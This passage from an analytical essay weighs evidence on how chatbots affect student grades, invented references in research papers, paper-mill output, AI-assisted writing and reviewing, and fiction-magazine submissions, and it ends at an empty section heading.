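A study by Naomi Hausman, Oren Rigbi and Sarit Weisburd at a large Israeli university found that grades in courses better suited to AI rose by about 1 point out of 100 after ChatGPT's release, and by 2.5 points among weaker students. Students who did better in these courses did no better in later ones where AI was less useful, which suggests that their grades had risen without extra learning.

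### School test scores and the summer dip in ChatGPT use

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) examines whether the same problem shows up in the test results of American schools. In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT activity was more than 50 per cent higher in term time than in the summer, when schools were closed. In states and cities where activity fell more over the summer, schoolwork probably made up a larger share of ChatGPT use, so test scores there should have suffered most if that use was harmful.

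The term-time increase had almost no relationship with the share of students who met the standard. Where the increase was 10 percentage points larger, the share of high-school students who met the standard in maths was 0.05 percentage points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. A few results for particular grades and subjects were statistically significant, but they were small, and some were positive and others negative.

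Places that took up ChatGPT quickly might also have recovered from the pandemic at a different rate, which could hide an effect. The author checked this with younger children, particularly those in Grades 3 to 5, who were probably not using ChatGPT for school. Their scores also showed no relationship with the summer dip, so different recovery rates are a less likely explanation.

This indirect measure reflects the share of ChatGPT use that was for education, not the amount, and it includes university students. Like any comparison between places, it misses harm that occurred everywhere. It also doesn't work for the later years. The summer dip vanished in 2025, probably because personal use of ChatGPT had grown so much that school holidays no longer made a visible difference.

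The result conflicts less with the ALEKS findings than it seems to. The trend line Rismanchian and colleagues fitted for high-school students implies that time on word problems had fallen by only about 7 per cent by spring 2023, and by about 18 per cent a year later. The effect on a whole test would also be small. If chatbots lowered students' scores on word problems by 5 percentage points, and word problems made up a third of a maths test, the average score would fall by 1.7 points. If a heavy-use region used chatbots 20 per cent more than an average one, and the loss were proportional to use, the two regions' average scores would differ by only a third of a point.

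*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* discusses three ways to reconcile its result with the belief that students use AI to avoid a great deal of work. Fewer students may do so than people think, they may make up for it before important tests, or the work they avoid may never have taught them much.

The last possibility would support the view that AI only revealed a problem, because it would mean schools had been setting useless homework all along. The worse answers in proctored ALEKS tests are evidence against this possibility for word problems, but they are too imprecise to settle the question even for those problems.

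### Why logs and surveys disagree

High-school students have reported about as much cheating since ChatGPT's release as before it, but the ALEKS logs show a large change over the same years. This is partly because the logs also reflect uses of AI that students may not count as cheating, such as pasting practice problems into a chatbot.

The result also depends on the researchers' use of an average based on logarithms, which is very sensitive to very short times. FutureEd reports that students went from about four minutes per word problem to less than three, and that the researchers suspect some students of spending only seconds. Suppose every word problem used to take 240 seconds, and students now paste one in ten into a chatbot and finish it in 10 seconds, while the other nine still take 240. The ordinary average falls by about 10 per cent, to 217 seconds. The average based on logarithms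 falls by 27 per cent, to 175 seconds, which is about the change the study found among college students. A modest amount of copying could therefore produce a drop of that size even if most students worked no faster.

Some students also hide their AI use. In an earlier study, Rismanchian and other colleagues followed 70 undergraduates and looked for signs that a chatbot had done most of their work. In a philosophy course, 20 per cent relied heavily on AI for every written assignment. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it. The researchers inferred AI use from the students' behaviour and writing, so some of those denials could be true. But if even half of the denials were false, a survey of the same students would have missed at least a quarter of the clearest cases.

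## Audits of invented references in research papers

Invented references in research papers are easier to detect than cheating by students, because an auditor only has to check whether each cited paper exists. Researchers who study cheating have to rely on confessions, disciplinary records or signs in students' work.

Chatbots invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages of published biomedical text and asked 26 models to supply it. The share of answers naming a paper that doesn't seem to exist ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time, to 98.4 per cent for the small model Ministral 3B. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3 per cent. None of the models could search the web, so chatbots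 with search may invent fewer references.

Measuring how many invented references get published requires an audit, in which software looks up each title from the reference lists of many papers in databases and flags the ones it can't find. The main difficulty is that many of the flagged references are real.

### How 17 per cent became 0.14 per cent

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0 per cent of the references in 50 survey papers about large language models could not be traced, and treated this as evidence that invented references were widespread. A reader then asked how that figure fitted with others in the paper. İlter rechecked the data and published a correction in November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which puts the rate of invented references at 0.14 per cent.

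Most of the error came from reading PDF files. Many references include a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publication. Software that extracts text from a PDF can lose the space after the code, and İlter's program then treated the code and the words after it as one identifier. No such identifier existed, so the program recorded a "confirmed hallucination". Titles that had lost their spaces also matched nothing, and the program counted fragments of tables as references. It found no references at all in 16 of the 50 papers.

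For the correction, İlter took the reference lists from the authors' source files, which yielded 9,281 references instead of 5,514, and reviewed the 326 doubtful ones individually. İlter judged only 13 of the 9,012 checkable references to be invented, though nobody else has confirmed these verdicts. None of the 13 was among the 939 that the first audit had flagged. That earlier count reflected faults in the audit's own software, since 652 of the 939 led to the work cited and 208 matched no reference in the source files.

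Invented references are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them even when a program makes few mistakes. Suppose 1 reference in 1,000 is invented, and a program catches it but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones. It then flags about 11 references in every 1,000, and about 10 of them are real. Existing tools can have much higher error rates. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, of which 71 were sound, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71.

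One of the five, RefChecker, flagged 36 sound references. Its developers used it for *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), which estimates that about one in twenty papers at two leading computing conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. They ignored minor errors and searched the web again for doubtful cases, which may have reduced false alarms, but the estimate could still be too high.

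Checking by hand removes most false alarms but takes a lot of work. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used software to look up 2.2 million references from eight computing conferences and flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking them and judged only 739 invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 suspicious references in papers on computing education. The largest group, 229, were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's database.

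### Counting the excess over the baseline

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, too many to check by hand. Even before chatbots, a small and fairly steady share of references matched nothing, because of formatting problems, badly extracted titles or works missing from the databases. The researchers treated that share as the baseline for false alarms and counted only the later excess as invented.

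If 30 in every 10,000 references were unmatched in 2022 and 70 in 2025, for example, the excess would be 40 in 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. The method can't identify which 40 of the 70 are invented, so nobody could use it to accuse an author.

The software looked for each title in two large databases. A language model then set aside news articles and other non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, and the software searched again, trying Google Scholar last. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the equation for the excess:

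U(i, v, t) = α + ε(t) + γ(v) + η(i, v, t)

U is 1 if reference i matched nothing and 0 otherwise. α is the starting level, and ε(t) is the extra chance of an unmatched reference in month t compared with November 2022. γ(v) adjusts for the journal or other venue v that published the cited work, since some venues are harder to find in databases, and η is the residual. Multiplying ε(t) by the number of references in month t gives the estimated number of invented ones.

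The same subtraction would have helped İlter spot the problem. The first program would probably have flagged about as many references in surveys from 2021, which would have pointed to the software rather than AI. But subtraction still couldn't have found the true rate. With two samples of 5,514 references and 17 per cent flagged in each, chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, ten times the 0.14 per cent that İlter eventually found. Chance was a smaller problem for Zhao and colleagues, who had millions of references, with fewer than 1 per cent unmatched in three of their four archives.

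The method assumes that ordinary errors would have continued at the old rate without chatbots. To test the results, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the share they judged invented agreed with the share the method predicted, but with samples of 100, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

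### The rise in invented references

Three of the four archives mainly hold preprints, papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers estimated its total from a one-in-ten sample.

| Archive | Main subjects | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
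| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, with the final months projected from a fitted curve. Nature's news team, working with the company Grounded AI, estimated that at least tens of thousands of 2025 publications probably contain invalid references generated by AI.

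The true number could be higher because the matching rules are lenient. For example, they accept a title that begins with a real one. İlter found a reference that added "with GPT-4" to a real paper's title and listed made-up authors, and these rules would probably have accepted it.

Invented references were more common where people seemed to be writing with AI. Zhao and colleagues ran a tenth of arXiv's abstracts through software that detects AI-style writing. Subfields with higher scores had higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with higher scores. A different detection method gave a correlation of 0.36 across subfields. This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that chatbots supplied the references, because an author in a hurry might use AI for the prose and also copy references carelessly.

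Inexperienced authors were also more likely to cite papers that don't exist. On arXiv, last authors on the affected papers had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. The gap was 73 per cent on SSRN and 27 per cent in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap had largely closed because the less experienced group's output had grown faster. Chatbots may have helped newcomers write more papers in fields they didn't know well enough to spot a false citation. But researchers normally publish more as their careers progress, so AI may not explain all of that growth.

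The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, even though researchers had taken up chatbots for writing by early 2023. Slow publication can explain some of the delay in journals but little of it on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the later arrival of AI tools that search the web and compile references automatically. They did not test this, and one might expect a tool with web search to invent fewer references, unless people also relied on it for many more of them.

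Smaller audits with hand checks also found a rise. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared papers from four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. It found no references with untraceable or reworded titles in the 2021 papers and 38 across 13 of the 2025 papers. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 invented references at one computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

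At the eight conferences that Xu and colleagues studied, an average of 0.89 per cent of papers had an invalid reference in 2020–2024, compared with 1.61 per cent in 2025. If the earlier rate would otherwise have continued, whatever changed accounts for (1.61 − 0.89)/1.61, or about 45 per cent, of the 2025 papers with invalid references. The errors in the rest resemble older ones. For example, 16 papers give the same wrong title for one well-known study, perhaps because a website's citation button supplies it.

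By these figures, invented references are an amplified harm. Bienz and colleagues found none for 2021, but that is weak evidence that the problem is new. Their 2021 sample was roughly the size of their later one, which had 353 papers, and at a rate of 0.89 per cent only about three papers in a sample of that size would be affected.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references got past existing checks, so their data contain evidence about both AI and institutions.

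ArXiv does not peer-review papers, but its moderators reject unsuitable ones with the help of screening software. The researchers obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, about 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8 per cent of all invented references were in papers that the moderators accepted. This is unsurprising, because moderators may read only the title and abstract, and the process is not designed to check every reference. The moderators kept out about a fifth of the invented references, mostly by rejecting papers with other faults.

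Journals have more opportunity than preprint servers to catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues started with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in journals or conference proceedings, and the researchers could compare 2,241 with the published version. They estimated that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after revision, peer review and editing.

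That figure covers only preprints that were accepted for publication. Journals may have rejected some of the others, so they could be stopping more invented references than this comparison suggests.

By the counterfactual test, AI and weak checks could each account for nearly all the invented references that reached print. If chatbots produced the whole excess, the 85 in every 100 that survived would never have existed without them. Journals would probably have caught most of the same 85 if they had looked up every reference. This resembles the hypothetical journal where AI accounted for 92 per cent of the harm and weak checks for 90 per cent. The claim about checks is less certain because Zhao and colleagues had no group of journals known to look up every reference.

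A journal's prestige is a poor substitute for that missing comparison. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by citation impact had markedly fewer invented references, and the bottom tenth had markedly more. Among most of the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear pattern.

Poor reference checking is older than chatbots. Systematic reviews had found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. This neglect is a weakness that invented references reveal.

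### Why the Lancet audit counted far fewer

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published another large audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP, the team examined 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and in early 2026, up to mid-February, one in 277. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

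With 2023 as the baseline, about 90 per cent of the affected papers in early 2026 are excess (1 − 277/2,828). But ChatGPT was available throughout 2023, and if it produced some of that year's cases, AI's share of the early 2026 cases would be larger.

Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in a single month of PubMed Central papers, twice as many as the Lancet team found in three years. Much of the difference probably comes from what each audit could count.

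The Lancet team started with references that had an identifier, such as a PubMed number. Their software compared the cited title with the title of the paper the identifier led to. If the two didn't match, it searched for the cited title in four databases and counted the reference as invented only if none of them had it. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team excluded references without a PubMed identifier. This left out about 28 million of the 126 million references.

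Those 28 million excluded references may well include most of the invented ones, since a paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own. The Lancet team's rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013 per cent of the references they checked, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27 per cent that Zhao and colleagues found. If just over 1 per cent of the excluded references were invented, that would account for the whole difference.

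A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* described a 2025 article in a materials journal with at least nine suspicious references, credited to names such as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". Their DOIs led nowhere, so the audit's method of following identifiers to real papers would have missed them even if the article had appeared in a medical journal.

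Likely errors also widen the gap between the two counts. About 91 per cent of the references that the Lancet team's system labelled as invented were invented, so around 360 of the 4,046 may have been mislabelled. But the team did not estimate how many invented references the system missed, and that number could be far larger. Zhao and colleagues counted anything that raised the unmatched rate after 2022, whether or not AI was responsible. Their total is the better guide to the scale of the problem, while the Lancet count is closer to a minimum. In both audits, the steepest rise starts in mid-2024, although their methods differ.

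### Paper mills, indexing and other explanations

Neither audit proves that AI produced any particular reference. The Lancet team said another possible cause of the rise was growth in paper mills, which mass-produce papers and sell authorship. In one surgical journal, for example, the same two people co-authored 11 papers in 2025 on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, and those papers contained 15 invented references.

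In the Lancet audit, 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two false references, whereas one might expect many papers full of them if paper mills were mainly responsible. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. İlter found more clustering, with 11 of the 13 invented references in two papers, but 50 papers are too few to outweigh the larger audits. A mill could also mix one or two inventions into a genuine list, so the pattern weakens the case for mills as the main cause without ruling it out. If a mill uses a chatbot to write its papers, both contribute to the same invented reference.

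In another case that looks suspicious, Bienz and colleagues traced a citation to a paper that existed only on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work. Somebody had uploaded it with empty figures on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The same profile later added 40 similar papers.

The rate of invented references could also rise if an archive added journals that check references less carefully. Zhao and colleagues left out the preprints that PubMed Central had begun to include, and the rise on SSRN remained when they looked only at social science. Comparisons of the same conferences over time are stronger evidence against this explanation, because changes in an archive's contents could not have affected them.

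Indexing delays could make real references look invented. Databases may not yet have added the 2025 papers that authors cite in 2025, but they have had years to add the papers cited in 2021. The number of unmatched references would tend to rise towards the end of an audit even if nobody invented any. But the rise began more than a year before August 2025, and the students who searched by hand confirmed about as many invented references as the method predicted. Delays could explain a little of the increase at the end, but probably not most of it.

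Changes in database coverage can also hide invented references. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite, even when it can't find the work itself, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. They accepted such an entry as real only if it had at least three citations or mentions, but an invented reference would pass if enough authors copied it. Some authors may now be copying invented references from Google Scholar or other papers without using a chatbot. If a chatbot made up the original, AI is still a cause of the copy, along with the author's failure to look for the paper.

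Copying is also the more likely explanation when the same invented reference appears in several papers. Topaz and colleagues had removed an invented reference from 50 of their test passages, and when the models made up a replacement, it was generally a different one.

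## Paper mills, rising output and peer review

Paper mills were selling authorship of research papers well before chatbots could write such papers. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven mills. One company in Russia had 7,907 of them on its website on a single day in October 2021. The median price for first authorship across the collection was $788.

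Prices might eventually show how AI has affected the market for authorship, since cheaper production should lower them. One Indian business cut its price for first authorship of a textbook from about $180 to $84 between June and December 2022, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

### What was failing before ChatGPT

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, compiled 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from paper mills, usually because they shared unexpected content with other papers. The number of these papers published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15. The researchers extrapolated this trend from 2020 onwards, so ChatGPT, released in 2022, did not contribute to it.

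If mills had kept to their old rate of doubling output every 1.5 years, they would have published four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Anyone who compared only those two years would blame AI for three-quarters of the 2025 total. But such growth can't last forever, so AI might also have sustained it when it would otherwise have slowed.

Some of the growth could reflect increased detection, because a paper is listed only after somebody notices it. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been common. They also checked whether uneven attention explains the differences between fields. In six related areas of RNA biology, journals corrected a similar share of papers, between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, which suggests that scientists reread papers in each area about equally closely. Yet retractions peaked at around 4 per cent in the worst areas, compared with about 0.1 per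 cent for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. This is good evidence that fraud is more common in some fields, but it doesn't show how fast fraud has grown.

The same study found that a few editors at the journal PLOS ONE handled a large share of its retracted articles. The journal published 276,956 articles between 2006 and November 2023 and has retracted 702 of them. Of its 18,329 editors, 45 (0.25 per cent) handled 30.2 per cent of the retracted articles but only 1.3 per cent of all articles. PLOS ONE has retracted about 1 in 17 of the articles these editors accepted, compared with about 1 in 560 of the rest. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used retractions as one of the signs to identify the 45, but they flagged only editors whose records chance could not easily explain. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted.

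All but the last year of that record predates ChatGPT. In Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), an official at PLOS says the publisher detected increased paper mill activity four or five years earlier and now screens papers, authors and editors more thoroughly.

Paper mills targeted the special issues of Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, and the guest editors were either inattentive or complicit, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023). Hindawi announced its first batch of more than 500 retractions in September 2022. In 2023 it retracted over 8,000 articles, which Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) describes as more than all publishers combined had ever retracted in a year. Retractions therefore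 peaked just after ChatGPT's release, but the clean-up had started before it. Writing, reviewing, publishing and investigating a paper also takes time, so chatbots can have written few of the retracted articles.

### Tests of peer review with fake papers

In 2005, a conference accepted a paper written by SCIgen, a program that drops random technical terms into fixed sentence patterns. According to *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010), it also adds random graphs and references. Some researchers later used such programs to pad their own records. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reports in *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) that he and a colleague found 262 of these papers in print, 197 of which had not been retracted.

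For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science in 2013, the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake cancer study to 304 open-access journals, which charge authors instead of readers. The study claimed that a substance from lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. But the treated cells had also received a large dose of alcohol, which kills cells, and the comparison cells had not. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 157 accepted the paper. Only 36 submissions drew any comment on the scientific flaws, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

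The Scholarly Kitchen's *open access sting reveals deception missed opportunities* (2013) gives the critics' main objection, that Bohannon tested no subscription journals and so could not show that open-access ones were worse. This objection matters less here, because the test still shows that many journals accepted obviously bad work nine years before ChatGPT. The test can't show how common this was in publishing as a whole, since nearly half of the publishers were on a list of suspected "predatory" ones. Even so, publishers in a respected directory accepted the work in 45 per cent of their decisions.

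Peer review was also open to fraud. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) found a cluster of reviewer accounts that submitted nearly identical reports, probably because a paper mill controlled them. Authors had recommended these accounts as referees for their own papers. The number of these reports rose sharply in early 2018 and then gradually declined.

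Some of these weaknesses caused little damage. Computer-generated nonsense made up only about 4.29 papers per million, according to Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov's *Tortured phrases* (2021). Journals that would print gibberish printed very little of it because few people had a use for it. A paper written by a chatbot is far more useful to a cheat because it makes enough sense to pass a quick reading.

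There is also no sharp line between the periods before and after AI. By October 2021, Cabanac and his colleagues had found 1,823 papers containing "tortured phrases", their name for odd rewordings of standard terms, such as "irregular timberlands" for "random forests", a statistical method. They already suspected that language models had produced some of the text.

### Whether mass production sped up after 2022

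The number of suspected mill papers in cancer research appears to have stopped growing in 2022. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers and of presumably honest ones. The model flagged 9.87 per cent of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share rose from about 1 per cent in the early 2000s to over 15 per cent in the early 2020s. The number flagged each year grew roughly exponentially until 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024.

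Some flagged papers are honest. In two tests, the model wrongly flagged about 1 and 4 per cent of honest papers and missed 13 per cent of mill papers. The true share can be estimated as

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives between about 7 and 10 per cent, if the test papers resemble the rest.

Scancar and colleagues suggest three reasons for the levelling off. Publishers may have started to succeed against the mills, databases may not yet list all the recent papers, or mills may have replaced their old templates with AI-written text. In the third case, a model trained on the old templates would miss the mills' new papers, and total output could still be rising.

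The number of papers based on public health databases has grown much faster. Researchers can download the results of NHANES, a large American health survey, and test each of hundreds of variables for an association with a disease. Some associations will appear by chance. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor. Only 13 of the links remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

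They identified 341 of these formulaic papers on all diseases. Their totals imply the yearly figures below.

| Year | Formulaic NHANES papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25, or about 4 a year | |
| 2021 | 11 | About 3 times the earlier average |
| 2022 | 33 | 3 times the previous year |
| 2023 | 82 | 2.5 times |
| 2024 | 190 by 9 October, or about 245 at that pace | 3 times |

Suchak and colleagues compare an average of 4 papers a year up to 2021 with 190 in 2024. The yearly figures show that the number was already tripling before anyone could have used ChatGPT to write a published paper. The comparison leaves out this earlier growth, which makes AI look like the obvious cause. The early counts are small, but the yearly figures show no sign that growth sped up after 2022.

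Something other than chatbots must have started the rise. Free software for extracting NHANES data had existed since at least 2019. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014–2020 had a main author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published since. A group of authors or mills may have found a profitable way to produce these papers in about 2021, and chatbots may then have helped them keep up a pace that they could not have sustained by writing the papers themselves.

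Many of these papers repeat each other. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same disease as another paper. They found 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year reported on the same link between kidney disease and scores for diet and lifestyle. But redundant papers had also quadrupled from 3 in 2021 to 12 in 2022, and those numbers are too small to establish the earlier growth rate.

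The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a broader study, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026). It used the trend from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would draw on each of 36 health data sources. Nine sources exceeded their forecasts by more than chance would explain. The number of papers using these nine roughly tripled, from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Genomics papers, which the researchers used as a comparison, increased by a factor of only 1.4.

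About half of the 2025 papers were therefore above the old trend, but AI may not explain all of that excess. The researchers chose the nine databases because their paper counts had exceeded the forecasts. A forecast based on total output can also underestimate a small group of papers that was already tripling every year. NHANES papers broke with their trend in 2023 and papers on drug side effects did so in 2024, while papers using CDC WONDER, an American database of death records, accelerated most in 2025. If ChatGPT were the only cause, all nine should have sped up at about the same time. The staggered timing suggests that people discovered the databases one after another. Spick and colleagues also can't distinguish paper mills from individuals working with chatbots, and some of the growth may come from useful new data.

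Later counts may instead fall because of publishers' policies. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that two major publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, no longer consider papers based on NHANES alone.

### Rising output from individual scientists

Scientists unconnected to paper mills also seem to write more papers when they use AI. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten versions. If a later abstract used words in the chatbot's proportions, they counted it as AI-assisted. They treated the date of an author's first such paper as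 the date the author adopted AI.

They then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adoption was associated with 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv, 52.9 per cent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN. The smallest gain for any group was 23.7 per cent, among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3 per cent, among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia.

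These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the increase. The method can detect adoption only when an author posts a paper, and each paper is another chance to be flagged, so the recorded adoption date will tend to fall in a productive period. But there is no obvious reason for this bias to be stronger among people who write in a second language, and they had the largest gains. This makes it more likely that chatbots did save authors time on writing.

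More papers are not a harm in themselves, but somebody has to review them. In *It’s time for academics to take community action on AI* (Moe-Pryce, 2026), a journal editor writes that several journals have reported yearly increases in submissions of nearly 40 per cent or more. At 40 per cent a year, submissions double in about two years, whereas the total number of published papers used to take 15 years to double. However, journals that report a surge are unlikely to be typical.

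Moe-Pryce also blames publishers. Open-access publishing rewards them for volume, and they saved money by cutting the copy editors who used to cross-check citations. In her account, things were "tolerable for a while" until paper mills and AI made dishonesty possible on an industrial scale. The harm she describes comes from an older cut in checking combined with a newer rise in the number of papers that need it.

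### Good writing as a sign of good research

Some editors and reviewers take clear, sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. It is a reliable sign only if researchers who do less careful work find it harder to write well. Spence's theory of signalling applies the same condition to degrees, which are evidence of ability only if less able people find them harder to earn.

Suppose 40 of 100 manuscripts contain sound research. Before chatbots, 30 of the sound manuscripts and 15 of the unsound ones are well written, so a well-written manuscript has a 67 per cent chance of being sound. With chatbots, 38 of the sound manuscripts and 55 of the unsound ones are well written. The chance falls to 41 per cent, barely above the 40 per cent for all manuscripts, so an editor learns almost nothing from the prose.

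Kusumegi and colleagues found a larger change than this. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch Reading Ease score,

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

where a lower score means more complex writing. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Perhaps authors with the weakest results let the chatbot rewrite the most, while those with strong results used it only to correct their English.

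The positive correlation in human-written papers is evidence that prose carried some information, so AI did damage a working signal. But the signal was already poor, because it favoured native English speakers over others with equally good results, and authors could improve their prose by paying an editor. Reliance on it was an old weakness that AI made more harmful. The same change also removed an unfair disadvantage for scientists who write in a second language.

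The reversal also suggests that reviewers were still doing their job. The study measured quality by peer review outcomes, so if reviewers had mistaken fluent writing for quality, the most elaborate AI-assisted papers should have done best, but they did worse. The main harm in this evidence is the time reviewers spent finding out that a well-written paper had little substance. The data end in June 2024, and weak papers written with newer models may be harder to detect.

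### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers have started using chatbots too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report in Nature that AI generated 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference. Such figures depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

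| Detector | Written by AI | Refined with AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The two detectors' estimates of the share of reviews written entirely by AI differ by a factor of nearly five, but both show some AI use in more than half of all reviews. Almost none of this use can be the continuation of an old trend. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) also found that AI text in reviews for the journal Nature Communications increased between 2022 and 2025. Its method sorts reviews into only two classes, so it probably misses many that a person wrote and AI polished.

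Whether these reviews do harm depends on what they replace. A reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot might otherwise have written a careful report, or just two lines about the formatting, as many of Bohannon's reviewers did. Human reviews were never very consistent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another AI conference, in which whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

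AI can also review papers openly. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, and produced all the reviews in less than a day. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions for further research, but saw them as a complement to human reviews, not a substitute. The conference used a purpose-built system with several stages of checking, so its success is weak evidence about what a hurried reviewer gets from an ordinary chatbot. A secret AI review also misleads the editor, who counts it as an independent expert's opinion.

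### Fiction magazines and self-published books

The change was more sudden in fiction publishing. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays for stories and accepts submissions from anyone. Before ChatGPT, its editor, Neil Clarke, banned a few people a month, mostly for plagiarism. In February 2023 he received about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 written by people, and he closed submissions for several weeks. Few of the machine-written stories were good enough for him to consider publishing, so the harm was mainly the time he lost and the delay for writers.

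Amazon responded to a similar worry in September 2023 by limiting authors to three new self-published titles a day. That still allows more than 1,000 books a year, far more than anyone could write unaided, so the limit stops only the most extreme mass production. No editor has to read a self-published book before it goes on sale, so customers do much of the sorting of good books from bad.

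## News traffic data and collected cases of AI misinformation

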